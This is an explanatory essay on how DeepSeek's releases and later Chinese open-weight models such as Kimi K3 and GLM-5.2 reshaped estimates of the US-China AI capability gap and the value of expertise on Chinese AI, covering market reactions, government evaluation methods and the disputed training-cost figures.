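# How DeepSeek and later Chinese AI models changed the value of expertise on Chinese AI

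## DeepSeek and the Chinese models that followed

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company affiliated with a hedge fund. In December 2024 and January 2025 it published two language models that came close to the best American ones, and over the next eighteen months several other Chinese companies did the same. Most people in Washington and Silicon Valley had assumed that China was years behind, so the releases raised the question of who in the West knew enough about Chinese AI to have predicted them. They also reopened an argument over whether the United States should race China on AI or work with it.

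### Four terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The group changes every few months. In late 2024 it included OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers it acquires in training. With enough hardware, they can then run the model, alter it, and keep their data away from the company that made it. Developers often keep the training data and code private. The leading American companies sell access to their strongest models and keep the weights private, while most Chinese developers release theirs.

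Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models, but doing it with a rival's model without permission is contested. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing so. Anthropic counted more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and some 16 million exchanges, according to the Bank of Italy economist Taboga (2026) in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. No court or regulator has ruled on the claim.

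Taboga also gives a reason to doubt that copying explains everything. If a model that imitates a stronger one has a 1% chance of straying from its teacher's path at each step of a task, it has about a 63% chance of straying at least once in 100 steps (1 − 0.99^100). Because it was trained only on the teacher's path, it has had no practice at getting back to it. Distillation should therefore raise scores on short tests more easily than performance on long tasks, though Taboga regards the question as open.

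US export controls limit which advanced chips and chipmaking tools can reach China. The main rules date from October 2022. Exporters need a licence to sell the restricted chips to any buyer in China, military or civilian. The Center for Humane Technology, an American nonprofit, issued a correction to one of its podcasts on this point. Training a frontier model takes thousands of these chips, so officials expected the rules to hold Chinese developers back.

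### The view before DeepSeek

On 7 May 2024 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, told Bloomberg TV that the United States was "two or three years probably" ahead of China, "which in my world is an eternity" (Barinka, Hyde and Alba, 2024, *Eric Schmidt on buying TikTok*). Such views were common at the time.

People who followed Chinese AI closely had said much the same. In *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) wrote that China was "years, not months" behind in language models. Chinese researchers they spoke to put the lag at two or three years or more. Baidu, the Chinese search company, had launched its answer to ChatGPT with prerecorded demonstrations. Of the Chinese models whose chips they could identify, 17 ran on Nvidia hardware and three on Chinese hardware. Co-author Jeffrey Ding, an academic who translates Chinese writing on AI, gave a slightly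 shorter estimate in an Asterisk interview, *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*. By his own count, comparable Chinese models came one and a half to two years after OpenAI's GPT-3.

American executives were citing China as a reason not to regulate AI, and these three writers thought the threat was inflated. They acknowledged that Chinese AI might "turn a corner". Their view was a fair reading of the evidence in mid-2023, but it was soon out of date.

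Schmidt changed his mind before DeepSeek gave others a reason to. At a Harvard forum in November 2024, he said that the United States was falling behind China in AI, according to *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Says U.S. Trails China in AI Development* (Mao and Patel, 2024). He said that he and others had expected to constrain Chinese developers by cutting off hardware and that "it worked for a while", but that Chinese firms now seemed to have enough chips anyway. In six months he had gone from one overstatement to nearly the opposite one, which suggests that he had little firm information for either.

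### DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-V3 came out at the end of December 2024, and anyone could download the weights. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token (a word or piece of a word), which makes it much cheaper to run than its size suggests. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that the company trained it in under two months on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a reduced-capacity version made for the Chinese market. It reports results comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a computing cost of under $6 million for the final training run.

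The larger reaction came with DeepSeek-R1, which the company released on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI had shown with o1 that this improves results in mathematics and coding, but had not explained how to train such a model. DeepSeek published its training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

DeepSeek's engineers began with the V3 base model and gave it questions whose answers a program could check. The model generated sixteen attempts at each question. The program rewarded attempts that reached the right answer in the required format, and training then made the better-than-average attempts more likely. The engineers gave the model no worked solutions. During training its attempts grew longer and began to include checks and fresh starts, and its accuracy on an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6%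 to 77.9%. The output of this first version, R1-Zero, was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so the engineers added examples of readable reasoning and further rounds of training to produce R1. They published R1 along with several smaller models distilled from it.

DeepSeek had released a model near the frontier, along with its weights and a description of the method. It also charged very little. Taboga's price comparison lists R1 at $2.19 per million output tokens and OpenAI's o1-preview at $60.

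Investors took several days to respond, until the first usage figures and outside analyses had circulated. On Monday 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, wiping $593 billion off its value, a record one-day loss for any company on Wall Street, as Carew, Cooper and Banerjee (2025) reported in *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*. Broadcom, another chip company, fell by more than 19%, according to Nusca (2025). Sellers reasoned that if a Chinese company could train and run a model this good for so little money, the world would need fewer chips than investors had assumed.

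That turned out to be wrong, at least for the period with available figures. Cheaper AI led people to use more of it. Taboga notes that Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the spring of 2025 to $82 billion a year later.

Governments reacted mainly by restricting use. Australia prohibited DeepSeek's products on federal government systems on 4 February 2025, and the Czech government placed a similar restriction on its state administration in July. In the US Congress, members of both parties proposed the No Adversarial AI Act, which would have barred federal agencies from buying or using AI from countries such as China, with some exceptions. Congress had not passed it by August 2026. According to the technology news site SiliconANGLE (2026), the White House hardened its existing position on technology exports to China. None of these measures dealt with the fact that open weights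 let an American company run a Chinese model on its own machines without sending anything to China.

### From Kimi K2 Thinking to Kimi K3

In November 2025 Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up founded in 2023, released Kimi K2 Thinking, an open reasoning model that beat OpenAI's GPT-5 on several measures. Moonshot was then worth $3.3 billion and had the backing of Alibaba and Tencent, two of China's largest technology companies. Some press coverage compared the release with R1, including The Star's *Why new model of China's Moonshot AI stirs 'DeepSeek moment' debate* (2025). Markets "barely batted an eye", according to an article on the magazine service Magzter.

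DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. The larger version, V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters. Like R1, V4 was cheap. It could also run on processors from Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, so users no longer needed American chips to run a strong Chinese model. It attracted less attention than R1 had.

Z.ai, another Beijing company, also known by its older name, Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 in mid-June. The timing helped, because days earlier US officials had briefly cut off some foreign users from Anthropic's most powerful models, Fable and Mythos. In announcing GLM-5.2, Z.ai said that frontier intelligence "should not belong to only a few people". The model's scores were close to those of the top American models, which undermined a consensus among Western analysts that China was at least six months behind, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils 'world's largest'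 open AI model Kimi K3* (2026).

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which at 2.8 trillion parameters was the largest open-weight model to date. Moonshot did not publish the weights until 26 July, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked the model third in the world. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) cautioned on the day of the announcement that early benchmarks and viral demonstrations might overstate how well the model did ordinary work.

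The phrase "second DeepSeek shock" comes from the headline *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026). One reason for the phrase was that the model came earlier than some had expected. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was among those who had not expected a Chinese model this close to the American frontier for another six months, and Elon Musk had suggested early 2027. The other reason was that share prices fell again. Taboga compared closing prices over the days when investors responded to each release.

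| Change in price | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large US companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 (mostly US technology) | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX (semiconductor companies) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | not listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not listed | −35.1% |

The broad indices fell by nearly the same amount, but the heaviest losses in July were at other Chinese AI companies. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for K3, less than a third of the price of Anthropic's Fable 5 but well above what Z.ai or DeepSeek charged, so K3 was not a bargain in the way R1 had been. Taboga thinks investors saw another credible seller at the top of the market and marked down the companies with the least to offer besides a good model.

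The share prices alone do not show that K3 frightened anyone, and the revised forecasts are better evidence that it did. Chip shares were already falling before K3 appeared, companies were reporting results, and fighting between the United States and Iran had flared up again. A Chinese columnist, 象先志 (2026), adds in *月之暗面带来"第三次冲击"* (roughly, "Moonshot brings the third shock") that Zhipu and MiniMax had other problems that month, including new share sales. The columnist counts K3 as the third shock, after R1 and Manus, a Chinese product that carries out tasks for its user.

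The American company Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 within days and passed K3 on the Artificial Analysis ranking, while Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because it lacked computing capacity. But opinion in Washington had changed. Ryan Fedasiuk, who studies US-China competition in AI at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China's lag had shrunk from six to eight months to something like weeks (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). Two months later, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called the gap "narrow and fragile" in the Associated Press article *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S.* (2026).

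### Who employs people to study Chinese AI

Reporters turned to a fairly small group of experts to explain K3. Besides Fedasiuk and Sacks, they quoted Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, and Grace Shao, who writes a newsletter on Chinese AI. Many of these experts work at think tanks and universities. Some think tanks have centres for China, such as the one at Brookings in Washington, which has devoted a podcast episode to AI in the US-China relationship.

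Other employers work less publicly. AI companies have an interest in knowing what their Chinese rivals can do, how they do it, and whether they used distillation. Government departments write the export controls and decide whether officials may use Chinese models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) test the models. Nonprofits publish research and translations, and some arrange track-two dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts from different countries.

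All of them had reason to want more help after 2024. After K3, officials in Washington alone had to decide how tightly to control foreign access to American frontier models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home, and how to get other countries to adopt American AI. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow 2026) discusses these three questions and quotes Fedasiuk as saying of the situation, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on." An essay in the journal American Affairs calls understanding China's approach to AI a matter of "existential importance" for judging America's own position.

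That is easy to say, however, and an employer may respond to a surprise by hiring engineers or banning the product, without changing its China desk. One question is therefore whether companies, governments, testing bodies and nonprofits created more paid work for people who understand Chinese AI. The other is whether a gap of months or weeks, rather than the years people had assumed, gave the United States better reasons to compete harder with China or better reasons to cooperate with it.

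## How far behind Chinese models are

In May 2026 CAISI, the US government's testing centre, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. In July, after Kimi K3, Fedasiuk estimated that China lagged by something like weeks, and Axios (2026) ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead*. By December the Chinese entrepreneur 祁瑞峰 (Qi Ruifeng, 2026) was asking, in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, why American models had moved ahead again. The models changed over those months, but much of the disagreement comes from people measuring different things.

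The capability gap is how far the best Chinese models trail the best American ones, usually measured in months. An analyst takes the strongest Chinese model, finds the American model it matches, and counts the time between the two release dates. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is the time Chinese developers will need to match today's best American model. Nearly every published figure is for the backward-looking gap, which analysts can work out from test results. A government planning its cyber defences would most like to know the forward-looking gap, but that requires a forecast.

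### Months, scores, computing power and use

Newspapers often report the gap as a percentage difference in test scores. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7%, Caixin Global (2026) reported in April. Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, found a gap of 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3%, again "the lowest on record". Bloomberg's June figure was more than twice what Stanford had published two months earlier, so these analysts cannot all have been measuring the same thing.

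The percentage gap between two models' scores is also a poor guide to the time between them. The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) into one index, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scores about 150 and GPT-5.5 about 158. The gap is only 5% of the higher score, but OpenAI released the models more than eight months apart. The percentage also depends on the index's arbitrary zero point. If Epoch added 1,000 points to every score, the gap would fall below 1% without any change in the models.

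Even on the same index, a gap in points can convert to different numbers of months. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by an average of 8 points, or four months, between January and May 2026. But it also finds that the frontier rises by 14 points a year, and at that pace 8 points would take about seven months. The frontier moves in jumps, so a lag counted from release dates depends heavily on which earlier model the analyst accepts as a match.

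The gap in computing power is much larger. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scores 148.2 on Epoch's index and took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train. xAI's Grok 4, released half a year earlier, scores 147.4 and took about 86 times as many operations, based on Epoch's rough estimate of 5 × 10²⁶. GPT-5 scores slightly higher than either and took perhaps 11 times as many operations as Kimi K2.5. Latecomers need less computing power because the leaders have already shown which methods work, and distillation may further reduce the amount they need. Computing power still limits how many experiments a company can run and how many customers it can serve, and a shortage of it forced Moonshot to pause subscriptions to K3.

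Chinese companies could win users even while their models stayed the same number of months behind. A business does not need the best model to sort its invoices, and a less advanced model is cheap when its weights are free. The House Homeland Security Committee's investigators found in November that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, though much of that use was hard to track (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). In *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026), an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies warned that America's focus on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

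Kimi K3 was close on some of these measures and far behind on others. In July 2026 it ranked first in a contest where people compare web pages built by models, with a rating of 1,679 against 1,631 for Anthropic's Fable 5. But it scored only about 39% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, where some OpenAI and Anthropic models scored close to 90%, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

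### How CAISI turns test results into months

CAISI's method comes from the psychology of exams. If a group of students sits overlapping sets of questions, a statistician can work out both how able each student is and how hard each question is. CAISI (2026) treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

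p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. Its chance of success approaches 100% the further its ability is above the difficulty, and zero the further it is below. CAISI runs the models under the same limits and estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results.

It then sets the scale so that each additional 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. (Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1.) In the V4 evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, which came out the same month, scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 has odds of 14 to 1, a success rate of about 93%. If V4 solves a harder task one time in ten, GPT-5.5 should solve it about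 six times in ten. If V4 solves an easy task 95% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it more than 99% of the time, and few testers would notice the difference.

V4's results fit this pattern. It trailed GPT-5.5 by 46% to 79% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning puzzles, and by 32% to 71% on a set of hacking challenges. The mathematics results alone would suggest that China had caught up, because V4 scored 96% or 97% on three sets of school competition problems and GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%.

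In the last step, CAISI converts ability into time. It plots every model's ability against its release date and picks out each one that beat all earlier models from its own country. It then fits a straight trend line for the United States and another for China, and compares the dates at which the two lines reach the same ability. V4 was roughly level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, and the two lines were also typically eight months apart.

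A model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking gets a single score somewhere in the middle, depending on how the fields are weighted. CAISI weighted five fields equally, so ARC-AGI-2, the only reasoning test, counted for as much as all three mathematics tests together. Someone who cared mostly about mathematics would give it more weight and get a shorter lag. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it did not pick them to make V4 look bad, but that does not make equal weights right. scaling01's objection to the hand-picked weights in another popular index applies here too. CAISI's formula also assumes that all tasks are equally good at telling strong models from weak ones, while Epoch's index estimates this separately for each benchmark.

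### Estimates since 2025

In its next assessment, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), CAISI found that GLM-5.2, from June 2026, was about level overall with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In cyber tasks it was level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The six-month overall lag is not directly comparable with the earlier eight-month lag, because CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 leave out ARC-AGI-2 and add a new test of hacking skill. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and V4 scored 44%, a difference within the margin of error.

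Britain's AI Security Institute has the best evidence of a change over time, because it compared models on the same tasks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) used 70 short cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty, from ones suited to a technically minded beginner to ones for a specialist with over ten years' experience. At every level, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best models from four months earlier. V4 Pro matched a model from five months earlier.

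The institute also ran the models through a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model nearly seven months older, while V4 Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that was not at the frontier even when it was released. UK AISI puts the overall lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for the open-weight models of January to September 2025. It gives less weight to the simulated attacks because it has far fewer of them.

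UK AISI cautioned that it had probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it did not tune its setup to get the best out of them. It also noted that two American models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had ever recorded, and that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would make similar jumps.

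*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers tests that the British and American governments' institutes ran together before Moonshot published the model's weights. The main test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser and measures how far it gets in turning each one into a working attack. K3 scored 32.2%, GLM-5.2 24.4% and the leading American models 76.2% on average, The Decoder reported. The American models reached the most serious stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, in about 20 of the 41 cases, and K3 never reached it. In a simulated network attack, K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best American models to step 28.5, though K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

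K3 was clearly better than any earlier open-weight model and clearly worse than the newest American ones. The 44-point difference partly reflects how far the frontier had advanced that spring, so it is not a measure of K3's lag in months. K3 could have trailed by the usual four to seven months and still scored this badly. The institutes called the results preliminary, and they based their estimate of K3's overall cyber ability on that one benchmark of 41 tasks.

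| Estimate by | Models | What was tested | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models since 2023 | Epoch's index | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| UK AISI | Open-weight models, January–September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Five fields | About 8 |
| UK AISI | V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Overall | About 6 |
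| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Cyber | About 4 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Epoch's index, preliminary | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |

### Developers' scores and outside tests

Chinese developers nearly always report a shorter lag than outside evaluators find. V4 was about as good as American models released two months earlier according to DeepSeek, and eight months earlier according to CAISI's tests. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, both released no more than two months before it. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found that it scored 42% on PortBench, well below the older Opus 4.6 at 60%.

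This doesn't necessarily mean that anyone faked a result. CAISI repeated one of DeepSeek's tests to check its own setup and got the same score. But developers choose which tests to report, and public test questions can end up in a model's training data. Moonshot published 35 benchmark results for K3, which beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and even Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 found that 24 of the 35 tested vision or multi-step computer work, and that the list had no cyber tests and almost no serious mathematics. An outside body can prevent this kind of selection by fixing its list of tests in advance, and it can keep the questions out of training data by using held-out tests, whose questions developers have never seen.

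Outside tests can also understate a model's ability. CAISI ran GLM-5.2's mathematics tests with a prompt that Z.ai had supplied, and without it the scores fell by 5% to 10%, so a tester who didn't use the prompt would have reported a wider gap. This effect is small compared with the difference between a two-month and an eight-month gap, so I would trust the outside tests over the developers' lists, though they may be a little harsh.

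The pattern also appeared before V4. Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, beat GPT-5 on several published measures, but CAISI found it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

### Whether the gap widened in the autumn

On the Artificial Analysis index, the one journalists and investors cite most, Moonshot's gap to the leader shrank from nine points to three within six weeks in the autumn of 2026. In July its K3 model had scored 57, and Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it third in the world. By September the firm had revised its tests, and K3 scored 44 against 53 for the leaders, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to the newsletter The Code. On 23 October Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 55, behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at 58. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that no open-weight model had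 ever come so close to the top.

At the end of October, Artificial Analysis changed its tests again, adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more questions that it keeps private. In early December, K3.1 Pro scored 47 and ranked twelfth, while Fable 5.2 led with 65. The gap had grown from 3 points to 18. Newer American models and the new tests each caused part of the increase, but the published scores do not show how much each contributed.

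祁瑞峰 thinks the new tests are fairer because models are now valued for finishing long, difficult jobs. An independent result is consistent with this view. Surge AI, a company that builds tests and training data, gave models 60 programming tasks that require a senior engineer's judgement. Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 scored 50.6% and K3.1 Pro 16.7%. But Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored only 16.1%, so the American lead on this test belonged to Anthropic and, some way behind it, OpenAI.

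祁瑞峰 gives three reasons to expect the gap to grow: tighter limits on Chinese companies' use of chips abroad, American companies' efforts to block distillation, and the growing use of AI to develop better AI, which most helps the companies that already have the best models. He cites an estimate by METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. But he concedes that there isn't yet enough evidence to say that a lasting difference in speed has opened up. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed 2026) reported in late November that the lag could reach nine months. That would be a setback for Chinese developers, but it is well within the range of four to fourteen months that Epoch has recorded since 2023.

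Trend lines give conflicting answers about whether Chinese models will catch up. In July scaling01 extended the American and Chinese trends on two indexes. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027, but on Epoch's they never would. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *On Kimi K3* that K3's preliminary score on Epoch's index fell exactly on the existing Chinese trend. If so, people following that trend should have expected roughly this performance from K3, even though the model alarmed Washington.

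### Models that companies have not released

All these lags are measured from one public release to another, but a company may use a model for months before selling it. Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, according to scaling01, and selected outside organisations got it on 7 April. A forum commenter in *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* compared Kimi K2.6, released in April, with Opus 4.6, released in February. K2.6 scored slightly higher, which suggests a gap of under two months. But Anthropic already had Mythos in February, and Moonshot had probably finished K2.6 only weeks before its release, so the commenter estimated the true gap at about six months.

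Moonshot's schedule is only a guess, and outsiders can rarely check when any company finished a model. Whether unreleased models should count also depends on the purpose. Available models are what matter to a company choosing a supplier, or to a hospital worried about hackers with a downloaded model. For a government asking which country will first have some dangerous ability, the models inside the companies matter more, and the public figures probably understate how far behind China is.

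scaling01's forward-looking estimate takes Mythos Preview as its target. On the trend for Chinese models as a whole, they would match it around March 2027, eleven months after its limited release, with a plausible range of about nine to fourteen months. The same analyst put K3's backward-looking gap at around five months. Both numbers can be right, because the American frontier had sped up between the model K3 matched and the model it still had to reach.

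### What has narrowed

The lag is certainly shorter than in 2023, when Ding counted one and a half to two years between GPT-3 and comparable Chinese models. It is much harder to show that the lag has kept shrinking since DeepSeek's R1. Cyber ability is the only field with a consistent before-and-after comparison. The lag there fell by two or three months between 2025 and mid-2026, but that was before anyone knew whether Chinese developers could match the American jump of April 2026. For general ability, the estimates from CAISI, Epoch and scaling01's version of Epoch's index nearly all lie between four and eight months and show no clear trend. About half a year is the best-supported figure for the summer of 2026. The December rankings suggest that the lag may have grown, but they show only a difference in points on a new set of tests. To convert that difference into a lag, someone would still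 have to identify the older American model that K3.1 Pro matches.

Chinese models narrowed the score gap on several indexes up to October 2026. Most of those indexes relied on public tests or on tasks that nearly all the best models could do, where a six-month lag is hardest to see. Epoch's estimates don't suggest that the gap in computing power has closed. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, took an estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, fewer than the original GPT-4 took in 2023.

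The strongest case for a Chinese advance is the lower cost of a given level of ability. UK AISI calculated that, on cyber tasks both models solved every time, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and V4 Pro cost $0.28. It used the developers' advertised prices, which may differ from what users pay. V4 Pro came out only five months after Opus 4.5 and performed about as well on the institute's short tasks.

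## What counts as expertise on Chinese AI

China AI expertise is the knowledge and skill needed to find out what Chinese AI companies, researchers and officials are doing, and to interpret it. Testing a model can measure what it does, but can't show who paid for it, how many chips the company has or whether officials were involved. A China specialist is someone whose main professional asset is China AI expertise. There are five kinds of this expertise, and few people have them all.

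| Kind of expertise | A question about DeepSeek that it helps answer |
|---|---|
| Reading Chinese sources | What has the founder told Chinese reporters? |
| Knowing the companies and their people | Who pays for the company, and whom does it hire? |
| Knowing how the Party and state make AI policy | Does an official certificate mean that the government backs the company? |
| Having working relationships in China | How do its researchers divide their chips between experiments and large training runs? |
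| Testing or analysing Chinese models | How good is the newest model at finding security flaws? |

Most scholars of China don't have this expertise. A historian of the Communist Party reads Chinese but has little reason to know which start-ups own computing clusters. Most AI engineers lack it too, since they can follow every equation in DeepSeek's papers without learning that a hedge fund backs the company. In *ChinAI Newsletter*, Jeffrey Ding contrasts his translations with the work of journalists and general China specialists, who rely on reporting trips and background knowledge.

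Being of Chinese origin does not make someone an expert on Chinese AI either. Someone who grew up in Shanghai may know nothing about the companies. *DeepSeek*, an article by Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in the American newsletter ChinaTalk, reports that even the Chinese AI community rarely mentioned DeepSeek until December 2024.

### Who wrote about DeepSeek before January 2025

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. That May he gave an interview to Waves, a Chinese business outlet. 于丽丽 (Lily Yu, 2023) reported in *The Madness of High-Flyer* that the new company was aiming for human-level AI and wanted to do more than reproduce ChatGPT. Anyone who followed Chinese business news could have known this. Tony Peng published an English translation in the newsletter Recode China AI twenty months later, on 27 January 2025, the day Nvidia's share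 price crashed.

DeepSeek became better known in May 2024, when it released V2 at about a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Zhipu cut a price within five days, and ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed. KrASIA's English-language article *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China* traced the price war to V2 and mentioned that High-Flyer owned more than 10,000 Nvidia chips. Another article, *A price war erupts among China's AI-model builders*, described High-Flyer only as a hedge fund "with its own model".

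Liang gave Waves a second interview that July. ChinaTalk translated it in November 2024, according to its later review, *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped*. In their introduction to the translation, *Deepseek*, ChinaTalk's editors called the company "the Chinese AI lab to watch". They explained that it did not need to sell products because High-Flyer paid for everything, and that its engineers had changed the basic design of language models, whereas most Chinese companies copied it. V2 needed only 5% to 13% as much memory as the usual design for one demanding part of the calculation.

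The Waves article also quoted admirers in America. The chief analyst of SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, thought the V2 paper might be the best of the year. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that Chinese models would become as much of a force as Chinese drones and electric cars. Neither is a China specialist, but they could judge DeepSeek from its papers, which are in English. ChinaTalk added information about the founder's aims, hiring and finances.

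Other specialists paid less attention. None of the seven issues of Ding's newsletter from 12 August to 30 September 2024 had DeepSeek in the title. This is weak evidence, since he may have covered the company inside an issue, but by the spring of 2026 he was giving it two issues in a month. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory monitors Chinese technology news. Its editors' picks for the weeks around V3's release, listed in *A year of Chinese tech advances* (2025), included an article on how Moonshot's troubles showed that Chinese model developers faced "significant headwinds". The article was a reasonable choice, but eight months after it appeared, Moonshot released the first of the Kimi models that would put the company near the top of the rankings.

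A few people acted on what they knew. DeepSeek's Chinese competitors cut their prices, and Andrew Carr, a former OpenAI employee, used V2's training setup for his own models. In a comment below the translated interview, a former ChinaTalk guest reconsidered an opinion given on the podcast in October 2023, that China would lag for a while. But investors sold Nvidia a month after DeepSeek published the V3 report, and Western governments restricted DeepSeek's products only after R1. The warning was available in English two months early, but the people with the most to lose either missed it or did not believe it.

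In February 2025, the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, asked whether analysts could have spotted DeepSeek from official Chinese records. *Predicting the Next 'DeepSeek Event'* suggests several signs, including a national "high-tech enterprise" certificate that a High-Flyer company affiliated with DeepSeek received in 2020 and again in 2023. DeepSeek's Beijing office also helped to draft a data security standard. These facts are accurate, but they would have been poor warning signs. According to a footnote, 8,463 companies in Zhejiang, High-Flyer's home province, had the same certificate in 2020, and 13,191 had it in 2023, so a watch list based on the certificate would have included thousands of companies from that province alone. It takes knowledge of how the state works to see that the certificate mostly brings tax breaks and similar help, and is little evidence of technical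 strength.

### The $5.6 million training cost

Much of the alarm in January 2025 came from V3's reported training cost of about $5.6 million. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* calculates this figure by assuming a rental price of $2 an hour for each Nvidia H800 chip and multiplying it by the total hours the chips ran.

| Stage of training | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
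| Teaching the model to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Training it to follow instructions | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

According to the next sentence of the report, the total excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, engineers remove one part of a design and train the model again to see how much that part mattered. They may run many of these experiments before a final training run. The total also excludes salaries and the cost of buying the chips. It was published before R1, the model that frightened investors, so it can't be the cost of that model.

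This is an ordinary way to state a training cost. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a smaller open model built by American developers, gives a cost of $2.75 million at the same $2 an hour. It adds that such figures leave out much of the work. For example, to choose a single setting for one stage of training, the developers tried four values in parallel, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. That took about 37,000 chip-hours, over seven times as many as DeepSeek lists for its whole final stage.

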